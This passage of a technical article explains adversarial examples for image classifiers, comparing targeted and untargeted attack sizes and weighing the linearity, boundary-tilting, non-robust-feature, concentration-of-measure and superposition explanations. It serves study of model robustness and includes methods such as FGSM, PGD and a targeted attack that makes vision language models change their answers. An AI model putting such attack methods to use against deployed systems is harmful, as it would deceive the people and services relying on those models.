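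| Carlini–Wagner | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time, and the iterated steps succeeded at least 98% of the time. With the L∞ attack, forcing a random target label required a change to the image about 1.5 times as large as causing any error did, and forcing the least likely label required one about 2.5 times as large. In the L2 norm, the ratios were 3 and 7.

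One 8-bit step is about 0.004 on this scale. Carlini and Wagner write that their L∞ attack can give an image "any desired label" by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This would change every value by at most one step, and the attacker couldn't choose the direction, since flipping that bit raises an even number and lowers an odd one. The averages in the table don't support so broad a claim, since they are about 1.5 steps for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely label. In the paper's introduction, Carlini and Wagner are more cautious and call the result "one extreme example". One step was probably enough for some photographs and some targets, but on average it wasn't enough for the hardest targets.

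Those results are for a network from 2015 without defences. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much more a picture must change to get a chosen label from newer and tougher classifiers, most of which they had trained on adversarial examples. They used three collections of pictures with 10 to 30 classes, each at four resolutions, and recorded the mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The square root of that figure is the distortion measure that Szegedy and colleagues used. Forcing a chosen label took 1.5 to 2 times as much of this distortion on average as causing any error, and forcing the hardest label took 1.7 to 2.5 times as much.

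For food photographs of 400 by 400 pixels, the distortion was 1.9 steps on the 8-bit scale when any wrong label would do, 3.1 for an average target label and 4.0 for the hardest. At 64 by 64 pixels, the figures were 4.5, 8.5 and 10.6. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found no pair of correct and chosen labels for which the attack was impractical. The ratios between their distortions are smaller than Carlini and Wagner's L2 ratios, perhaps because the hardest of 30 labels is closer to the correct one than the least likely of 1,000.

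They also argue that the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen label should become negligible as pictures get larger. Their theorem assumes that every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of all possible images. Guaranteeing that a distortion can reach a chosen label then takes only about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) more L2 norm than guaranteeing that it can cause any error. For 1,000 labels with equal shares, this is about 1.5, whatever the number of pixels. By contrast, the L2 norm of a distortion of one 8-bit step grows with the picture, from 0.4 at 64 by 64 pixels to 2.7 at 400 by 400.

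But the theorem also assumes that the pictures in each class are spread widely over the space of possible images, and the same paper's measurements show them packed into a tiny part of it. With the measured values, the formula for the untargeted case gives a probability below zero, which guarantees nothing. The experiments partly support the prediction. The ratio of targeted to untargeted perturbation size was lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest for the food photographs and pictures of vegetable seeds. For the third collection, of AI-generated images, the ratio fell and then rose, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to numerical error in very small perturbations.

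An attack's average success rate can hide large differences between target classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports an attack that, without access to the network's weights, produced "hen" 63.4% of the time but "Labrador" only 18.6%.

Differences between models can be larger still. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks models that answer in words, in one case changing the answer from "a military tank" to "an ambulance". FastVLM gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 26% of the time, but Phi-3.5-Vision did so only about 2% of the time, whatever the budget. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but the low rate could also mean that the attack was weak. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3, a single-step attack with random targets also succeeded 2% of the time, and their better attack then succeeded on every photograph.

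## Can near-linear behaviour explain why a tiny change is enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Even a linear function, they argued, can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected that the cause was the networks' high nonlinearity.

### How small changes add up

Take a classifier with a single score, w·x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. A perturbation changes this score by w·δ:

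$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

Within an L∞ budget of ε, the most damaging perturbation follows the signs of the weights, just as FGSM follows the signs of the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The L∞ norm of this perturbation is ε for any n, but its effect is proportional to n. With 100 times as many inputs and the same m, the same limit on each value lets the attacker move the score 100 times as far.

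*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* has an example with ten inputs and weights that are all 1 or −1. The score starts at −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 4.7%. Changing every input by 0.5, up where its weight is 1 and down where it is −1, adds 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5, so the score rises to 2 and the probability to 88%.

Random changes of the same size do much less. If k of the ten inputs move in the right direction, the score changes by k − 5, so it becomes positive only if k is at least 9. This happens for 11 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns, or about 1%.

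For n equal weights with random signs, each term is εm or −εm with equal probability, so the average effect is zero. Each term has variance (εm)². The variances add up to n(εm)², and the typical size of the sum is the square root of that, εm√n. The aligned change therefore has √n times the effect of a typical random one. For GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs, √n is about 388. Unequal weights reduce this factor. If only a tenth of the inputs had any weight, it would be about 123.

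A linear model responds only to the part of a picture that lines up with its weights, even if the rest of the picture is much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture.

### How steep would GoogLeNet have to be?

In the panda experiment, the gap between the logits for "gibbon" and "panda" moved by at least 5.3. If the gap responded linearly all the way from the clean photograph to the altered one, its average slope per input value was at least

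$$m = \frac{5.3}{0.007 \times 150{,}528} \approx 0.005$$

If the pixel scale ran from −1 to 1, changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum would move the gap by only 0.01 at this slope, which changes the odds between the two labels by about 1%. Testing the pixels one at a time would therefore reveal nothing alarming.

With equal slopes, a random pattern the same size as the one added to the panda image would typically move the gap by 0.014. It would have to change every value by about 2.7 to move the gap by 5.3, and that is more than the whole range a value can take.

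So a linear response with very small slopes could explain why the panda was misclassified. The figure doesn't show whether GoogLeNet's response was linear, because it gives the output only at the two ends of the step.

### Why would a deep network be nearly linear?

The units that replace negative sums with zero are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. For a given picture, each one is either on or off. Until a change to the picture switches a unit on or off, the network computes its logits as weighted sums of the pixel values, as a linear classifier does.

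Designers chose such units because they make training easier. Training sends gradients backwards through many layers, and a ReLU that is on passes them through at full strength. The older sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response, and at its flat ends the gradient almost vanishes and learning stalls. People who train sigmoid networks therefore try to keep the units in the middle of the S, which is nearly straight. Goodfellow and colleagues say that maxout units and LSTMs, which process sequences, were also deliberately designed to be nearly linear. They conclude that models that are easy to optimise are easy to perturb.

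"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not attribute the vulnerability to depth itself. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around every training picture, which a linear classifier can't do. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

A network made of linear pieces can still curve sharply if the pieces are short. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) notes that the exact linearity of ReLU networks is "very local". The argument therefore depends on whether a network stays nearly linear over a distance as large as the perturbation.

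### What do the original tests support?

The simplest test was the attack on logistic regression, which raised the model's error rate on 3s and 7s to 99%. Logistic regression is exactly linear, so this shows that a model doesn't need depth to be vulnerable. It is weak evidence about the panda, though, because the panda's perturbation was about 70 times smaller.

The experiment in Karpathy's post is closer to the panda example. He trained a linear classifier on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and fooled it with changes that were hard to see. But the classifier labelled only 3% of unaltered photographs correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose.

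Goodfellow and colleagues added the FGSM pattern to a picture of a 4 in varying amounts and plotted the ten logits of a deep maxout network. The plots were made up of straight segments, and the network gave wrong labels over a wide range of ε. Goodfellow later did the same with a photograph of a car, scaling the perturbation from −10 to +10 times, and found that the logits were linear far from the data. These results are good evidence that adversarial examples don't sit in tiny, isolated pockets. They are weaker evidence for the linearity explanation, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, and linearity far from the data is little guide to how the logits behave over the short stretch where the label first changes.

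The other tests compared classifiers on MNIST digits, using FGSM with ε = 0.25:

| Classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| The same, trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| The same, trained with noise drawn evenly from −ε to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | not given |
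| MP-DBM, a network that also models the digits themselves | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Training with noise hardly helped. This is expected if the network is nearly linear, since random noise usually leaves a linear score almost unchanged and so gives the network little to learn from. But it is also expected under any other explanation in which harmful directions are rare. However, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that training with Gaussian noise increased the average distance to the nearest error. The two results are compatible, because a network can become harder to fool with a small change and still fail nearly every time when changes of up to 0.25 are allowed.

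The ensemble was a test of whether each network has its own weaknesses, which averaging would cancel. It did no better than a single network when the attack targeted all twelve, and its error rate was still 87.9% when the attack targeted only one. However, the twelve networks differed only in their random seeds, so their shared weakness could come from the training data or the design as easily as from linearity. The MP-DBM result is evidence against the idea that a classifier would be safe if it learned what real digits look like, but it covers only one such model.

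The RBF network provides the sharpest contrast, because its units respond strongly only near a stored pattern. Its average confidence on clean digits was 60.6%, far above its confidence in its mistakes under attack. With linear units, confidence can instead increase the further a picture moves. The comparison therefore supports linearity as an explanation for confident mistakes, but it doesn't show that nonlinear units give the right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with similar units, and every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training set.

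### Does the effect really grow with the number of inputs?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the εmn argument leaves out the original score w·x, which is also a sum of n terms. If weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes as pictures get larger, w·x and w·δ both grow in proportion to n, and their ratio doesn't change.

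To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers got 2.7% of clean digits wrong. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The large pictures had 51 times as many pixels, but this barely reduced the change per pixel that the attack needed.

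They also constructed a linear problem without any adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these pictures ignores the left half and gives all 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight, m. If an attacker starts from a black right half and brightens each of its pixels by ε, the score rises by 5,000εm. Reaching the boundary takes a rise of 5,000 × 0.5 × m, so ε has to be 0.5 however many pixels there are. The right half is then mid-grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes.

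The best reply to the objection about dimension comes from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They agree that a factor of n is too large, because weights don't keep their size as n grows. Programmers usually start training from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, so that signals neither explode nor die out on their way through the layers. With such weights, the positive and negative terms of w·x mostly cancel, and its typical size doesn't depend on n. The terms of an aligned change don't cancel, and they add up to about

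$$\varepsilon \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times n = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The attacker's effect therefore does grow relative to the ordinary signal, but by √n instead of n.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for untrained networks of many common designs. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. The L1 norm of the input gradient, which is the predicted rise in the loss per unit of ε under FGSM, grew in proportion to √n. The networks with larger inputs were easier to fool but no less accurate on clean pictures. Strong enough training against attacks removed the dependence on size.

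That last finding probably explains the result for Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits. They strongly regularised their classifiers, meaning that training penalised large weights, and they mention that weaker regularisation would have given lower error rates. More inputs give an attacker more values to change, but whether this helps the attacker depends on the weights that training produces.

### Tilted boundaries

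Tanay and Griffin propose a different cause. In many directions in the space of possible pictures, natural pictures hardly vary. A classifier's weights in those directions barely affect its test accuracy, so its boundary can tilt until it lies close to the pictures. An attacker can then push a picture across the boundary with a small change in one of those directions.

In one of their examples, pictures have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from 9 to 81 degrees, changes the label of only 0.2% of the pictures. But a picture one unit from the untilted boundary is 0.99 units from the boundary at 9 degrees and 0.16 units from it at 81 degrees, so the attacker needs a change less than a sixth as large.

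Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of their black-and-white pictures with pure noise and trained two linear classifiers. The regularised one was allowed some training errors, and its weights stayed within three degrees of the line between the two class averages. The second classifier had to label every training picture correctly, including the noise. Its weights ended up almost at right angles to that line, and barely perceptible patterns that looked like static could make it misclassify pictures.

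In a more extreme case, they rescaled MNIST so that every direction had the same variance, which magnified directions that contained almost only rounding errors. The resulting linear classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it.

Karpathy's ImageNet classifiers fit this pattern. A strongly regularised one was 1.6% accurate, and fooling it took a noticeable change to the picture. One with very weak regularisation was 2.8% accurate, and virtually invisible changes made it assign 100% confidence to the wrong class.

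Tanay and Griffin's account is better read as an amendment to the linear explanation, although they present it as a rejection. The worst-case change in a tilted linear classifier's score is still εmn. They add an explanation of why the weights can be large in directions that carry little ordinary signal, and why some linear classifiers are much easier to fool than others.

Their further suggestion, that overfitting also causes the adversarial examples of deep networks, has less support. They tested only linear classifiers, and overfitting alone doesn't explain why many of the digits altered by Szegedy and colleagues also fooled networks trained on different digits. In favour of the suggestion, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the networks' input gradients shrank on training pictures and grew on test pictures. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*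 (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt.

### How far does the straight line go?

If a network's logits were exactly linear, the logit of at least one wrong label would rise relative to the correct label's at a constant rate along the FGSM direction. A large enough step would then make the network misclassify any picture, and an even larger step could never restore the correct label.

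ImageNet networks don't behave like this. Inception v3's accuracy under FGSM hardly fell as the budget rose from 2 to 16 steps on the 8-bit pixel scale, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that it stayed about the same up to 32. At the slope calculated for the panda, a budget of 16 would move the gap between two logits by about 95, far more than any lead mentioned so far, yet more than a third of the photographs in Kurakin and colleagues' test kept their correct label.

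Attacks that took many small steps still produced a wrong label for almost every photograph within that budget, so the gradient at the clean picture was evidently a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour 16 steps away.

*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) uses the same comparison to test linearity. If the loss is linear enough, one-step and multi-step attacks should succeed about equally often. For two CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks, the multi-step attack became much more successful than the one-step attack as training progressed. Against ordinarily trained networks, however, one-step FGSM is only slightly weaker than multi-step PGD, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), although PGD reduces their accuracy to zero whatever their size.

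A more direct measure, which *SORA* (2026) credits to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at a clean picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For logistic regression, it is always 1.

Training can even make a network's loss more curved. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that a network trained on FGSM images can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss so that the gradient at the clean picture misleads FGSM. The second outcome is a form of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under stronger attacks suddenly falls to nearly zero while clean accuracy stays high. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle to fast training methods. *Are Fast Methods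 Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) cites earlier work in which FGSM training was stable only at smaller perturbation budgets, as one would expect if the straight-line estimate is good only over short distances.

This casts doubt on one of Goodfellow and colleagues' results. Training on FGSM images reduced their maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured both rates with FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) warns that evaluations with FGSM alone are not fully reliable.

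### Is straightness or steepness to blame?

Training that makes networks robust tends to make them more linear. "Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa" reports that the loss of an ordinary network curves strongly in certain directions, and that adversarial training removes much of this curvature. If too much linearity were the whole problem, we would expect robust training to make networks less linear.

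*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) describes an experiment that bears on this directly. For each picture, let γ be the largest difference within the budget between the real loss and its straight-line estimate:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|J(x+\delta) - J(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x J(x)\big|$$

Networks trained on adversarial examples made with only one or two gradient steps had a jagged loss and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack. A network trained to keep γ small, also using two steps, had a smooth loss and 44.5% accuracy under that attack on CIFAR-10.

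A straighter loss may help because cross-entropy can't fall below zero. If the loss J on a clean picture is close to zero and stays within a small γ of a straight line across the budget, it can't slope steeply, because a step in the direction that lowers it would then make it negative. The predicted rise, ε‖∇J‖₁, is therefore at most J + γ, and the loss anywhere within the budget is at most 2J + 2γ. If J and γ are both 0.05, this limit is 0.2, which is below log 2 (about 0.69), so no change within the budget can alter the label.

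Goodfellow and colleagues' claim, however, was that the logits are nearly linear, and the loss can curve even when the logits don't. As a picture moves from a confident correct label to a confident wrong one, the cross-entropy loss starts almost flat and then becomes steep, even if every logit changes at a constant rate. Curvature in the loss is therefore only indirect evidence against near-linear logits. The failure of FGSM at large budgets is stronger evidence, because it concerns the predicted labels rather than the loss.

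An attacker needs the network's output to change steeply and roughly linearly across the whole perturbation. That seems plausible for a change as small as the panda's. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 8-bit steps. The average size of the input gradient almost completely determined how often the attack succeeded, whichever of several training methods they had used. Penalising large gradients also protected the networks about as well as training on multi-step attacks did. The panda's change was probably about 0.35% of the range, so the linear account has good support at that scale, though the evidence doesn't come from GoogLeNet itself.

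Ford and colleagues found more evidence for it by treating the boundary near each picture as flat. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at a distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For CIFAR-10 pictures, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 away, although the noise itself has a typical length of 5.5. Most of the test pictures lay close to this prediction.

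One ImageNet example was a photograph of a panda. Noise with σ = 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a much closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024, so a flat-boundary estimate based on one wrong label can greatly overstate the distance to another.

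*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) objects that this line of work doesn't explain where the errors in noise come from. The linear account has a similar gap, because it explains how the effects of many slight slopes add up to change the label, but not why training produces those slopes in directions that mean nothing to people. Later proposals attribute these slopes to non-robust features, which are useful patterns that people don't notice, or to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

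## What other explanations have been proposed?

Researchers have not agreed on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, expect several causes to contribute. To explain why training produces the slight slopes that an attacker exploits, different researchers have looked at the pictures, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, and how networks store what they learn.

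### Patterns that help but are easy to reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT propose that training produces the slopes because they help the network choose correct labels. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network will use any pattern that helps predict a label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

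The definitions are for two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\text{useful:}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful:}\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

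Here 𝔼 means the average over all pictures. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose that a picture has only two values, which vary independently within each class:

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agreement with the label, 𝔼[y f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same after the worst change of 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.71 |

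The two values predict the label equally well, but a change of 0.2 hardly affects the first and reverses the second. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its accuracy is 92%, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the first value. If an attacker can make a change with an L2 norm of 0.2, the more accurate classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, and the other's falls to 79%. Training for accuracy has made the classifier's output change steeply in a direction in which the two classes are very close together.

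Ilyas and his colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, with two Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions. They prove that training against an attacker makes the classifier rely less on directions like the second one.

### A network that learned from wrong labels

To show that real pictures contain such features, the MIT researchers trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong. They went through these steps:

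1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training picture the next class in the list as its target, so that every dog gets the target "frog" and every cat gets "deer".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD towards the target, keeping the L2 norm of the perturbation within 0.5.
4. Save the altered picture with the target as its label, and discard the original.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and test it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

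An L2 norm of 0.5 is an average change of about 2.3 steps on the 8-bit scale, so people see ordinary dogs labelled "frog" and ordinary cats labelled "deer". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would label dogs in the test set "frog" and get almost everything wrong. The new network labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It gave the label that the visible pattern suggested, such as "frog" for a dog, only 16.2% of the time.

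In a second version, the researchers picked each target at random, so that what people could see was no guide to the label. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones:

| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
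| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those on Restricted ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes. If every original class has the same number of test pictures, a program that labeled every picture "dog" would score 58%.

A control experiment supports the CIFAR-10 result. The researchers repeated the next-class version with perturbations computed on a network trained on adversarial examples. A new network trained on the resulting pictures predicted the true label 5.8% of the time and followed the visible pattern 65.5% of the time. The useful information in the original experiment must therefore have come from the perturbations, and only those computed on an ordinary network contained enough of it.

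They also tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original, then gave the result the original's label. In principle, the new pictures kept only the features that the robust network used. Changing only the data made a network trained in the ordinary way more robust. When trained on the new pictures, it labelled 85.4% of clean test pictures correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could make changes with an L2 norm of 0.25. When trained on the original pictures, it labelled only 4.5% correctly under the same attack.

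This is hard to explain if adversarial examples come only from linearity or some other property of the network's design. The relabelling result is also hard to explain by overfitting alone, which Tanay and Griffin had proposed as the cause of tilted boundaries. If the perturbations exploited only accidental patterns in one training set, a network that learned from them would do no better than chance on new pictures.

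### How far does the result generalise?

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on this work, together with the researchers' replies.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of features that people can see. An attack that pushes a picture towards "frog" might make it slightly greener, and a network could learn from many such traces. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only features he had shown to be robust. With random targets, it labelled 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so such traces explain a good part of that result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure, but the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. With next-class targets, his classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance. He concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of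 that result, as the MIT researchers had claimed.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful. He trained ten more networks on the same task as the one under attack, and searched for a perturbation that moved only that network to the target t while the other ten kept the correct label y:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ J(\theta, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J(\theta_i, x+\delta, y)$$

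With an L∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled its own network 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of its examples produced the target label on a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks:

| Attack used to alter the training pictures | Gives the true label | Follows the visible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
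| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A small perturbation can fool one network without containing any useful information about the classes. Nakkiran calls these examples bugs, and concludes that whether an attacker finds bugs or examples that do contain useful information depends on how the attacker searches.

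Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the pictures have no fragile features. Every picture is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 in each pixel value. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

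Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, but say they meant only that useful, fragile features exist, so fixing the bugs won't remove the problem. They also argue that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, since the examples that didn't fool other networks were also the ones that taught a new network nothing. Their reply is weaker where they stress that networks in the next-class experiment learn the hidden pattern better than the visible one. That was true in their own test, but ordinary PGD gave the opposite result in Nakkiran's L∞ version. The existence of fragile features is well supported, but how readily a network learns them over visible ones seems to depend on the attack and its budget.

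In another of the comments, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the perturbations can't just be encoding the old network's weights. They added that copying the features the old network used is what they hypothesize happens, since the new network could do well on new pictures only if those features were useful.

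In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected to calling non-robust features "useful", arguing that a useful feature should also help under other kinds of training. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each in four ways. One used labels, and the other three were self-supervised, meaning the network learns from the pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached with unaltered pictures. In the worst of the four cases, this ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

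Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to the pattern in a backdoor attack, a shortcut that works only for the kind of training that produced it. But they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, so their result may only mean that each kind of training has its own fragile features. GoogLeNet was also trained with labels, so their objection doesn't affect the explanation of the panda. It does count against the stronger claim that these features belong to the pictures, regardless of how a network learns from them. They also found that networks trained on the robust version of the data had little robustness against AutoAttack with an L∞ budget, which weakens the evidence from the second MIT experiment.

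### Is there always a mistake nearby?

A second family of explanations relies on concentration of measure, a property of spaces with many dimensions. In such a space, almost all of a spread-out set of points can lie close to any region that contains more than a tiny share of them. *Adversarial Spheres* and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, both from 2018, take this approach. As Ilyas and colleagues summarise the argument, for certain distributions of data any decision boundary must lie close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust.

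One result of this kind assumes that each of a picture's n values comes independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of such pictures that a classifier gets wrong. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives

$$\text{share of pictures within } r \text{ of a mistake} \ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where r is an L2 distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right-hand side is the share when a flat boundary separates the mistakes from everything else, and the theorem says that no other shape keeps more pictures away from them.

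With an error rate of 1%, at least half of the pictures lie within 2.33σ of a mistake, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ. These distances don't depend on n, but two random pictures are typically σ√(2n) apart, which is 549σ for GoogLeNet's 150,528 values. Almost every picture is therefore over 100 times closer to a mistake than to another random picture.

The theorem applies regardless of how the classifier works or was trained. Reducing the error rate helps very little. With an error rate of one in a million, half of the pictures would still lie within 4.75σ of a mistake. To increase that distance to 10σ, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 10²³.

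The theorem applies to any classifier, including a person sorting pictures into classes. If photographs met its assumptions, a person who mislabelled 1% of them would also mislabel a slightly altered version of nearly every other photograph. A distance of 4.65σ amounts to only 0.012σ per value in a picture of GoogLeNet's size, and people are not known to misread ordinary photographs after changes that small. Anyone who claims that adversarial examples are inevitable for every classifier has to explain why people don't seem to be fooled this way.

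The most likely explanation is that photographs don't meet the assumptions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so their values are far from independent, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found from measurements that natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Alternatively, people might have such mistakes near every photograph, but nobody has found them because nobody can compute the input gradient of a brain. A third possibility is that people make almost no mistakes on typical pictures, but their error rate would have to be far too low to measure.

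Ilyas and colleagues object that geometry can't be the whole reason ordinary classifiers fail, because researchers have trained reasonably robust ones on standard image datasets. A geometric limit may still exist for larger changes to an image, but it would not explain why an ordinary network fails on changes of a size that a differently trained network can withstand.

### More features than dimensions

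The third family concerns the numbers inside a network. Researchers who study these numbers often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with d outputs has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and its cost is that activating one feature also slightly activates others. If feature i has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length 1, the network reads feature j as

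$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. It is usually small for natural pictures because most features are absent from any given picture, so their strengths are zero.

An attacker can activate features in combinations that natural pictures never contain. Suppose 50 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. If an attacker changes the strength of each by 0.1 in the direction that raises "gibbon", the total rise is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the directions were random, "gibbon" would typically change by about 0.07. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but the small contributions come from overlapping features instead of pixels. This may also explain why perturbations look like noise, since most of the changed features have nothing to do with gibbons.

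Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the data. A network can store more features when each appears less often, because they seldom interfere. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally went with greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In their example, the average overlap between features in an ordinary network was twice that in a robust one.

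Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition through the width of the network. Their network had to find which of k classes had the most evidence in its input, after passing everything through a layer of only m numbers. The layer's input weights, $W_e$, and the directions $w_j$ and $w_k$ along which the network reads classes j and k determine the best perturbation for turning j into k under an L2 limit:

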